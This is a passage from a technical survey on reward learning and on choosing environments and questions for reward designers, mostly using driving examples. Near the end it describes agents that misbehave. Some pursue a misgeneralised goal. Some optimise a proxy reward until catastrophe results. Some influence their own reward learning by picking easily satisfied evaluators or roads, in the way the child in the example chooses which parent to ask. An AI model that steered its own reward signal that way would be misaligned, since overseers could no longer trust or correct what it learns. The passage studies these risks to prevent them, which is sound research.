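DYNASTO, AuthSim and MARL-OT run a finished driving program and record what it does. They can show that the program fails, but not whether its reward caused the failure. One of the two programs tested in MARL-OT follows hand-written formulas for keeping its distance, so no learned reward could have caused its failures. The DYNASTO controllers learned from a reward for high speed, avoiding collisions and staying in the right lane. Humeniuk and colleagues attribute the crashes to weaknesses in the controllers' decisions, but they did not check whether the crashes scored well under that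 reward.

He and Dragan's method has the opposite limitation. They assume that the planner and the model of the world work well, so they treat any bad driving as a problem with the reward. To separate the two causes, an engineer could take a crash from one of the search tools, find a safe manoeuvre that was available in the same scene, and score both with the written reward. The reward needs revising if the crash scores higher, and the policy needs improving if the safe manoeuvre does. This test requires access to the reward function, which an outside tester may not have.

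### Choosing environments by violation count

A rule checker can also choose environments for a reward designer. The checker plans a drive under the current proxy reward in every development environment, counts how often each drive breaks a rule, and shows the designer the environments with the most violations. This approach is common in industry, according to He and Dragan, who argue against it.

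One reason is that the count leaves out tailgating and near misses like those in their expert study. Near misses are useful to a designer because she has to judge whether the driving is acceptable, and her answer helps define the limit.

The count also flags some good drives, such as those with a justified emergency stop. If every possible manoeuvre on a road requires three steps of hard braking, the count is at least 3 under any reward. The road may then rank near the top even though the car is driving as well as possible and the designer has nothing to correct. The difficulty score has the same weakness.

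A violation count also can't be used to choose between environments once the car passes every check. The count is then zero in all of them, even if the designer would dislike the driving in many.

He and Dragan argued from examples and did not compare violation count with the other selection rules, so we don't know how well it performs. But counting violations takes only one plan per environment, so a program can scan all 274,000 development environments, whereas the information rule scores 64 random candidates. If the current reward causes a collision on one road in 10,000, a full scan finds about 27 such roads, while a random draw of 64 has a 0.6% chance of including at least one.

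Rules can also measure near misses. One measure that Yang and colleagues compared is the braking needed to avoid a crash, which is the squared difference in speed divided by twice the gap. A car that closes at 6 m/s on a vehicle 10 metres ahead needs to brake at 1.8 m/s². A checker could flag any drive that needs more than a set amount of braking, but someone has to choose that amount.

### Training on written traffic rules

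The UK Highway Code's rule on following distance covers tailgating. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) translates that rule into logic that a program can check, along with rules on driving at a speed suited to the conditions and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists. To check following distance, the program multiplies a basic stopping distance by the largest of four factors, for traffic, visibility, road surface and vehicle type.

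The driving model takes a camera image, the car's state and a navigation instruction, and produces throttle and steering commands. The researchers first trained it to copy an expert program, then used reinforcement learning. The reward was the average result of the rules that apply (+1 if the action obeys the rule, −1 if it breaks it), plus a small bonus, minus the squared difference from the expert's action. The overall pass rate on about 3,600 held-out images rose from 92.9% to 97.6% with the best of three training methods.

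An explicit list of rules is useful for auditing because an engineer can see which requirements a model fails. The model that only copied the expert passed 92.9% of the checks overall but failed every time it had to slow down for a pedestrian. It drove at a safe speed on icy roads only 43.6% of the time, partly because the expert itself had broken that rule. After training on the rules, the model passed both checks every time, but its score for following distance, on a scale from −1 to 1, improved only from 0.75 to about 0.80. Learned weights don't show which requirements a model fails. For example, a weight of 4 on the car feature doesn't show whether the car will stop for a child.

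Written rules also need no model of how a designer makes mistakes. If a rule is correct and the program reads the scene correctly, the check catches the same hazard every time. A learner with 500 sampled reward functions may have lost the one that predicts the hazard.

These figures measure compliance with the rules as the researchers wrote them, because the same checker supplied the training reward and graded the test. During the test, the model predicted a few steps of motion from recorded simulator images and did not drive. A second vision model interpreted each scene, and if it overlooked a pedestrian, the checker did not apply the rule about giving way.

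The three rules also mostly reward slowing down. When driving straight, the best variant braked in 38.7% of cases and accelerated in 4%, compared with about 30% and 10% for the others. Some of this may be the caution that the rules require, but the reward has no term for completing the journey, so only the penalty for departing from the expert's actions discourages the car from crawling. A reward built from traffic rules is therefore still a proxy reward, and the designer has to find the environments where it goes wrong.

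### A driver's test for reward functions

Rule checkers test what a car does in particular scenes. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) ask in *Value Alignment Verification* how few questions a tester needs to certify that a robot's reward produces the right behaviour everywhere in an environment. They call this a "driver's test". In the simplest case, the tester knows the true reward, the robot acts optimally for a reward of its own, and both rewards are weighted sums of the same features. The robot is exactly aligned if every policy optimal under its reward is also optimal under the tester's.

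For each state, the tester compares the best action a with a worse one b. If Φ(a) and Φ(b) are the total features that follow from each, the robot's weights w′ must satisfy

w′ · (Φ(a) − Φ(b)) > 0

Each inequality rules out half of the possible weights. Many inequalities follow from the others, so the tester can drop them and turn the rest into questions. The robot can answer these questions by reporting its weights or by reporting which of two trajectories it ranks higher.

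The merging example, with its true weight of 4 on the car feature, shows how the test shrinks.

| Road | Right choice | Weights that lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| Open road | Merge | Below 10 |
| Medium gap | Merge | Below 5 |
| Narrow gap | Wait | Above 1.7 |

A weight below 5 is also below 10, so the open road is redundant. Two questions, about the medium and narrow gaps, certify a car for all three roads. The designer's weight of 1 fails at the narrow gap. A weight of 2 is only half the true weight, but it passes because it produces the right behaviour on every road in the test. A car certified with that weight would make the wrong decision on a fourth road where the right choice changes at a weight of 3.

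Brown and colleagues also prove that a tester who can build the test environments can verify a robot across an infinite family of environments by watching it in two. Amin and colleagues' task, in which a person stays in a state or leaves it, helps explain why two can be enough. Their agent needed a binary search because it did not know the reward. A tester who knows the reward only has to check that the robot leaves when the bonus for staying is slightly too small and stays when it is slightly too large. The tester can check every state at once, using one environment for the first check and another for the second.

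The certificate requires the tester to know the true reward, which a reward designer lacks. Brown and colleagues suggest that a person who can't write down her reward could first answer questions so that a program can infer it and generate the test. The test is then only as good as the inferred reward, so this approach still needs a good way to choose questions. The certificate also requires the robot to act optimally for some reward. A trained neural network may not, and then its behaviour on the test roads doesn't determine its behaviour elsewhere. Exact verification is impossible when the tester can only watch which actions the robot takes in a given environment. And if both rewards lack a feature, as Alice's lacked one for overnight flights, the robot can pass every question and still buy the wrong ticket.

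### Training in the environments with the most regret

Even a correct reward can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralisation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse rewarded for reaching cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese is almost always in the top left corner, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese. The difference only appears when the cheese is elsewhere. By the test above, the fault is in the policy, because the written reward would have given a higher score for finding the cheese.

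Domain randomisation may not correct the mistake. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops once the agent is within 0.02 of the best possible average, it may stop with this mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such a policy can do much worse after deployment. If 95% of the new mazes have the cheese elsewhere and the mouse can lose more than 0.5 in each by ignoring it, the average loss can exceed 0.475.

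Their alternative is to minimise the mouse's largest regret in any maze, where regret is the gap between its reward and the best possible reward. One program trains the mouse while another looks for mazes where its regret is largest. As long as the mouse ignores the cheese, the second program can keep moving the cheese away from the corner. If the mouse can see the whole maze, some policy is optimal in every maze, so the smallest possible worst regret is zero. A policy whose worst regret is within 0.02 of that minimum is therefore guaranteed to lose at most 0.02 in any maze, and on average over any mixture of mazes.

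In gridworld experiments, domain randomisation led to goal misgeneralisation, while current regret-based methods were more robust. The regret-based methods did not always find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, and the agent sometimes still pursued the wrong goal. The guarantee also covers only mazes the second program can generate. If the cheese is in the corner in every available maze, training cannot reveal that the agent has learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese.

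Kleine Buening and colleagues' rule for choosing where to ask for demonstrations averages regret over a belief about the reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues calculate regret from a single reward that they assume is correct, even in the rare mazes where the two goals require different behavior. If that reward is wrong, their method makes the agent pursue it more reliably. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' gridworld, the designer's lava weight was arbitrary because her map had no lava. If the weight happened to be positive, a robot that avoided lava would have high regret, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues' method would generate more maps with lava until the robot learned to walk into it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that a written reward may be wrong in such corner cases, and suggest that future methods treat the true goal as uncertain there.

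## What happens when the method's assumptions are wrong?

A rule for choosing environments scores them using a description of the world and a model of the person who answers. An error in either can make the learner choose the wrong environment or draw the wrong conclusion from a sensible answer. Most of these errors have a remedy, but researchers have tested only a few remedies with real people.

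### Situations that no available environment resembles

Villin and colleagues guarantee a small loss in the environments the learner could choose from. For any other environment P, they prove a weaker result. After n rounds with m demonstrations each, the loss in P is at most of the order of

d_eff · d / (n · m) + g(P) · B²

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of weights that the available environments can identify, and d_eff is a similar number adjusted for the noise in the demonstrations. More demonstrations shrink this part of the loss.

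The term g(P) · B² stays the same however many demonstrations the learner collects. Some changes to the reward would leave the expert's behaviour the same in every available environment, so demonstrations in those environments cannot reveal them. The factor g(P) is the largest curvature in P along such changes, which measures how strongly they would alter her behaviour in P. B is the largest size the learner allows for the weight vector.

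Suppose the development roads contain vehicles and cones but no cyclists, and the deployed car comes up behind a cyclist. The reward for passing is 2 minus the weight on closeness to cyclists, which is truly 3, so passing is worth −1. The cyclist weight never affected a demonstration, so the learner's estimate stays at its starting value, say zero, and the car's estimated reward for passing is 2. Under the exponential model with β = 2, the car passes 98% of the time, while the expert would pass 12% of the time. Counting the bonus for varied behaviour, the car loses about 1 in reward each time it meets a cyclist this way. More demonstrations with only vehicles and cones would not reduce this loss.

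Villin and colleagues found the same effect in the artificial worlds they tested. Learners that saw only one environment stopped improving, and the problem grew as the environments in the set became more varied. An imitation method that trains a single policy to copy the expert across randomly sampled environments did not avoid the problem. After training on the arbitrarily diverse sets, its worst loss on new environments was 24.47 (multiplied by 100, as before), about the same as reward learning from one fixed environment.

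Only a wider set of environments can remove this part of the loss, whatever the selection rule. An engineer can check for some gaps in advance, because the parts of the reward that an environment can reveal depend on its dynamics and features, not on the true weights. A program can therefore compute them before anyone gives a demonstration. If the engineer has a model of a road the car is likely to meet, she can test whether driving well on it depends on any part of the reward that the development roads leave undetermined. The cyclist road would fail this test, but she cannot test a road that nobody thought to model.

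### Features that nobody included

In the cyclist example, the reward at least had a weight for cyclists. Often the designer thinks of a feature only after she has seen a failure, as Alice would after her first overnight flight. He and Dragan's learner then recomputes its belief from every proxy it has received:

P(v | w₁…w_n, M₁…M_n) ∝ P(v) · Π exp( β v · φᵢ ) / Z(v)

φᵢ lists the features of the behaviour that the i-th proxy produced. These include the new feature, which a program can compute afterwards. The sum Z(v) covers all the proxies the designer could have written, including those that use the new feature.

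This last choice can mislead the learner, because the designer could not have used the feature before it existed. Suppose on an earlier road the car could merge at once through a puddle and splash a pedestrian, or merge a little later. Merging at once gives a reward of 1 minus the splash weight, and merging later gives 0.5. Without a splash feature, every proxy she could write made the car merge at once.

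Suppose she now adds the feature, half of the proxies in the enlarged set lead to each manoeuvre, and β is 1. A designer choosing from the enlarged set would write a proxy that leads to splashing the pedestrian with probability 0.08 if the splash weight is 3, and 0.62 if it is 0. The learner therefore treats her old proxy as about eight times as likely under a weight of 0 as under a weight of 3, and counts it as evidence that she doesn't mind splashing pedestrians. It could avoid this error by letting Z(v) cover only the proxies that were available when she wrote each one. Both probabilities would then be 1, so the old proxy would give no evidence about splashing.

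The true reward may also combine known features in a way that no weighted sum can express. Suppose Alice minds an overnight flight only if it includes a stop. If she can choose between a $6 overnight flight and an $8 daytime flight, both nonstop, she takes the cheaper one. If both flights have a stop, she pays the extra $2 to fly by day. A fixed penalty for flying overnight can't explain both choices, but an interaction between the two features can. Simple questions can therefore reveal a complicated reward, which is why Mindermann and colleagues could recover a quadratic reward while offering only weighted sums.

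The experimenters hope that the quadratic reward can stand in for something more complex, such as a neural network, but they tested an easier case. The learner knew that the reward was quadratic in features it already had, and the experimenters drew the true reward from the finite list of candidates that the learner searched. This learner could not discover a feature it didn't already have, whatever Alice answered.

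### Features that go together by accident

An irrelevant feature can also mislead the learner if it happens to correlate with the relevant one. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this in rewards learned from people's comparisons, in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. The learned reward was more often wrong when the input included distractor features that had no effect on the true reward, when the stated preferences were noisy, or when the learner saw only part of the state. An agent that optimised a wrong reward moved away from the situations in the training data, towards behaviour with a high predicted reward but a low true one.

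*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) studies the problem in learners that use a fixed set of recorded comparisons. It cites a video game in which the agent must collect a coin that is always at the right end of the level. An agent trained there can mistake running right for the goal.

A level with the coin on the left would distinguish the two explanations. A learner with a fixed dataset has such a level only if somebody recorded one, while a learner that chooses its environments can request one. But it will do so only if it still gives both explanations some probability. Four neural networks trained on the same levels might all have learned to reward running right. They would then agree about the new level, and a rule that selects levels where the networks disagree would skip it. Moving the coin at random would work better in that case.

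### How reliable is the person?

Every belief update uses the rationality factor β, which many researchers set to 1. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) found that overestimating β does much more damage than underestimating it.

Environment C from the earlier example shows why. Passing there is worth +1 or −1 with equal probability. Suppose it is really worth −1 and the designer's β is only 0.5, so 38% of the time she mistakenly writes a reward that makes the car pass. After that mistake, a learner with the right β raises its probability of the wrong weight from 50% to 62%, while a learner that assumes β = 2 raises it to 88%. In the opposite case, where β is really 2 and the learner assumes 0.5, a correct answer raises its confidence in the right weight to 62% instead of 88%, so it only needs to ask more questions.

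Ghosal and colleagues prove that if a person never makes a mistake, the true reward fits her answers best whatever β the learner assumes. If she does make a mistake, the probability of that answer under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

Ghosal and colleagues calibrate β by giving the person a known reward function, asking her to answer as if it were her own, and fitting β to her answers. In gridworlds with 1,000 candidate rewards, they used four known rewards with five answers each, then asked five questions about the unknown reward. With very noisy simulated people, the fitted β led to significantly lower regret than β = 1 and did about as well as the true value. Fitting β also helped when people made systematic errors that the exponential model does not describe, including in a study with real participants. The procedure took 20 calibration answers to interpret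 five real ones, so it is worthwhile only if the designer will answer many more questions. The researchers say they chose it for simplicity rather than practical use.

A wrong β also affects which environment the learner chooses, because the learner scores environments by predicting the designer's answers. Suppose it can ask about one of two roads. On the first, passing is worth +0.25 or −0.25 with equal probability. On the second, passing is worth +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. The designer's β is 1, but the learner assumes it is 10.

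| Road | Worth of passing | Gain the learner expects (bits) | Gain it gets on average (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close call | +0.25 or −0.25 | 0.61 | 0.011 |
| Clear difference | +1 or −1 | 0.47 | 0.059 |

The last column shows how much information her answer would give a learner that knew her true β. The learner with the wrong β picks the close call, where she answers almost at random. It would get about three times as much information on average if it chose between the two roads by tossing a coin. It can't detect the problem from its own scores, because it computes them with the same wrong β.

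Ghosal and colleagues found a similar effect when a learner chooses between kinds of question. The learner gets more information from comparisons than from demonstrations when people are unreliable, and more from demonstrations when they are reliable. A learner that overestimates β therefore asks an unreliable person for demonstrations and learns the wrong reward.

In He and Dragan's simulated experiment, the learner assumed a β up to a hundred times too high, yet choosing environments by information gain still beat the other rules. All the rules used the same wrong β, so the experiment does not show how much a calibrated value would have reduced regret. Mindermann and colleagues advise tuning β to the application, because a value that is too low wastes questions and one that is too high can make the learner fit the person's mistakes.

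### What could the person have chosen?

The learner also has to know which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a robot that watches someone buy peanuts. The robot assumes she can see both an expensive pack with flashy packaging and a cheaper, duller one with more peanuts in it. If she never saw the cheaper pack, the robot will wrongly conclude that she likes flashy packaging or doesn't care about price.

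The harm from a wrong assumption depends on the kind of error. In the worst case, the person's choice is the worst of the options the robot thinks she had, judged by her true reward. The robot then updates strongly towards the opposite of what she wants. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that a designer who is unsure should lean towards the errors that do less harm.

The splash example above is an error of this type, and reward design creates many more chances for it. A designer with six sliders tries a few dozen settings at most, but the learner assumes that she considered every proxy in its sample. If she never tried a high weight on cones, her low weight is weak evidence about whether she minds driving near them. Mindermann and colleagues avoid most of this problem by offering short lists of complete reward functions, because the designer sees every option and can watch the behaviour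 each one produces. When she writes a proxy from scratch, as He and Dragan ask her to, the learner has to guess which alternatives she considered.

### Experts who fall short of the model

Demonstrations raise the same problem, since real experts do not act exactly as any model predicts. Villin and colleagues extend their guarantees to experts who deviate from the assumed model, for instance because the learner assumes the wrong size of bonus for varied behaviour. The loss then includes an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the best behaviour.

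Loosening the model also has a drawback. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, discuss a learner that watches someone drive safely. If the learner assumes that the driver is perfect, few rewards fit what it sees. If it allows for some mistakes, more rewards fit, and the worst error among them is larger. A strict model therefore reduces the error that the learner can calculate, but it may exclude the true reward, and the learner cannot calculate the error that results.

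Their preferred remedy is to ask for more feedback, possibly chosen by active learning, and keep only the rewards that fit both the old and new feedback. A learner can then start with a cautious model and still narrow down the candidate rewards. This works only if the model of the new feedback is also right, since otherwise the second round can rule out the true reward.

### When chosen questions do no better than random ones

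In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the learner's model of a person is wrong. They studied moral judgments, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney, given how long each has waited and how many years of life each would gain. They simulated people's answers and compared choosing pairs of cases at random with two other methods. One picks the pair closest to the learner's current boundary between "prefers the first" and "prefers the second". The other uses a Bayesian belief and picks the pair with the largest information gain.

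In one set of simulations, the person's preferences changed after the first few answers. She might simplify her rule to save effort, make it more complex or replace it entirely. With few features, the Bayesian method recovered from the change and soon did better than random choice. With many features and a drastic change, both active methods did as well as random choice or worse. They had chosen their early questions to refine an estimate of her old preferences, and they chose later ones using an estimate still based on her old answers.

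A learner that assumes the wrong type of model can at best find the best model of that type. When a person decided by a short series of yes-or-no tests and the learner assumed a weighted sum, even the best weighted sum predicted her answers badly. When the mismatch was large, choosing questions actively worked about as well as choosing them at random. Noise mattered less if the person wavered mainly between options of similar value, and the Bayesian method kept its advantage in that case. When the weights varied from answer to answer, it kept its advantage only if the variation was small.

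These simulations use pairs of cases and don't change the environment, so they apply to reward design only by analogy. But a designer may well change her mind as she watches the car. A learner that shows her one near miss after another may make her more cautious than ordinary driving would, and the order of the scenes then affects the reward. Repeating an early environment later would be a simple way to check for this, because a designer whose standards have shifted would give a different answer.

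Random environments offer some protection against wrong assumptions because the learner's errors don't affect which ones are picked. Adding a few to the chosen environments would help the designer notice when her answers no longer fit the learner's predictions. Even one random choice would have helped when the rule got stuck on the jail square.

### Larger problems and neural rewards

The clearest successes of chosen environments come from small problems. Villin and colleagues' worlds have at most 49 states, and their method must find the best policy for every environment each time the reward estimate changes. He and Dragan plan thousands of drives at once, which is possible because a program can compute how a small change in the steering changes the score. They consider simply replacing that planner with reinforcement learning intractable, and they leave open how to combine the two efficiently.

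Neural networks would allow rewards that depend on camera images instead of a list of features. Kleine Buening and colleagues' algorithm for simulated robots and Reddy and colleagues' ReQueST both learn such rewards, but they have to approximate the belief with a handful of networks or estimates. The disagreement among these is only a rough measure of uncertainty.

Villin and colleagues propose a compromise, which Mindermann and colleagues had also mentioned. The candidate rewards would share every layer of a neural network except the last, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers that the earlier layers compute. The learner could then treat those numbers as features and use the existing mathematics. Villin and colleagues leave this to future work. The compromise would bring back the problem of missing features, because the learner would have no weight to estimate for a danger that the earlier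 layers don't represent.

### Choosing questions for language models

Developers who train language models with rewards learned from people's comparisons of replies also have to choose which questions to ask. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes a method that selects both the conversation to judge and the "teacher" who judges it, since some teachers are more reliable than others. The method uses the Fisher information, which is closely related to the curvature in Villin and colleagues' rule.

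In a simulation with a non-linear reward, the method's mean squared error in estimating the reward's parameters was 0.61 in one setting, compared with 1.57 for random choice. Choosing only the conversations gave 0.66 and choosing only the teachers gave 1.14, so most of the gain came from choosing the conversations. In another setting, random choice's error was lower than before, at 1.13, but the full method's was lower still, at 0.68.

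The simulation also tested wrong values of β. The researchers added a random amount of up to 3 to each teacher's β, but only in the calculation that selects conversations and teachers. Ghosal and colleagues stress that β matters both when a learner chooses its questions and when it interprets the answers, and this test covers only the choice. Performance stayed stable under these moderate errors. In the example of the two roads, however, a tenfold error was enough to make the learner pick the worse question.

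Choosing a conversation is choosing an environment only in a limited sense. When a chatbot writes a single reply, the prompt sets the situation in which the reply is good or bad, as a road does for the car. But the reply doesn't change any later state, so there are no dynamics to vary. A model that runs programs and edits files over many steps has a real environment, and varying its tools, its permissions or the contents of its files would be like moving the cones.

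### A reward fixed in advance

The remedies so far rely on getting more information from the person. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* how much information would be enough for an extremely capable agent. They consider what they call consequentialist rewards, which score outcomes without regard to how the agent brought them about.

They define a catastrophe as an average true reward below a threshold V†, which lies between two reference points. The upper point is the best result that a policy can achieve without any information about the environment or the true reward. For example, a humanoid robot with random controls falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The lower point is the result when a very capable agent optimises a reward unrelated to the true one. The agent may rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal,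 and they expect the true reward to be close to zero in that case.

They prove that a proxy must carry at least

(1/p) · D( V† ‖ q )

bits of information about the true reward to stay above the threshold. Here q is the average true reward from optimising the best unrelated reward, plus half its standard deviation. D is V† log₂(V†/q) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − q)), which grows as q approaches zero. For each outcome, take the average chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and p is the highest of these chances. Dividing by p reflects the need for alternatives. A safe outcome is of no use if the agent cannot reach it, so the designer has to specify about 1/p of them.

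With invented values of V† = 0.5, q = 0.001 and p = one in a million, D is about 4 bits, so the proxy needs about 4 million bits. Each choice between two options gives at most one bit, so the designer would have to answer at least 4 million questions, which would take about 11,000 hours at ten seconds each. Marklund and colleagues' estimate for a coding agent is far higher. They suppose that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might need millions or billions of such descriptions.

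The theorem holds under strong conditions:

- The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment.
- The agent then knows the environment and finds the best policy for the proxy.
- Which outcomes are attainable is unrelated to how good they are.
- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so judging one outcome teaches the learner nothing about any other.

The merging task clearly violates the last condition, because six weights determine the reward of every possible drive, so an answer about one road gives information about all the others. Marklund and colleagues relax the condition by sorting outcomes into groups that share a reward, while keeping different groups independent. They argue that the requirement stays about as large, assuming that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all out of reach. If some outcomes in a group were attainable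 when others were not, a larger group would be easier to reach and the designer would need to specify fewer groups. How much the theorem should worry a designer therefore depends on how far her judgments generalise. Missing features make its pessimism more plausible, because her past answers give no information about how new outcomes differ in those features.

The choice of environment can also violate the theorem's first condition. If the designer answers questions in the environment the agent will face, she only has to judge outcomes the agent can reach there. In the simplest case Marklund and colleagues analyse, the factor 1/p would then disappear, reducing the example's 4 million bits to 4. This works only as far as someone can anticipate that environment, so the problem of coverage remains.

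Marklund and colleagues suggest two remedies. The first is to limit the agent's capability. They prove that, under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information can do better than an uninformed policy if the agent optimises it weakly enough. In practice, developers limit optimisation by keeping a trained model close to its starting point or stopping training early, which gives up some of what the agent could achieve. The second remedy is to keep updating the reward after deployment, partly by asking the designer about outcomes the agent is unsure of. Marklund and colleagues leave open when this would prevent a catastrophe.

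Continued learning creates a new risk if the agent that earns the reward also influences what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) compares such an agent to a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Becoming a banker would earn a reward of 10, and becoming a doctor would earn 1. If the child wants the highest reward and knows that the mother will recommend banking and the father medicine, the child will ask the mother.

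A deployed car could manipulate the reward it learns by asking about its driving only on roads where the designer is easily satisfied. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if the reward it learns depends only on facts about the environment, not on what the agent does, and they describe a way to convert any learning process into an uninfluenceable one. Scoring environments by information gain alone removes the most direct incentive to manipulate, because it keeps the choice of questions separate from the pursuit of reward.
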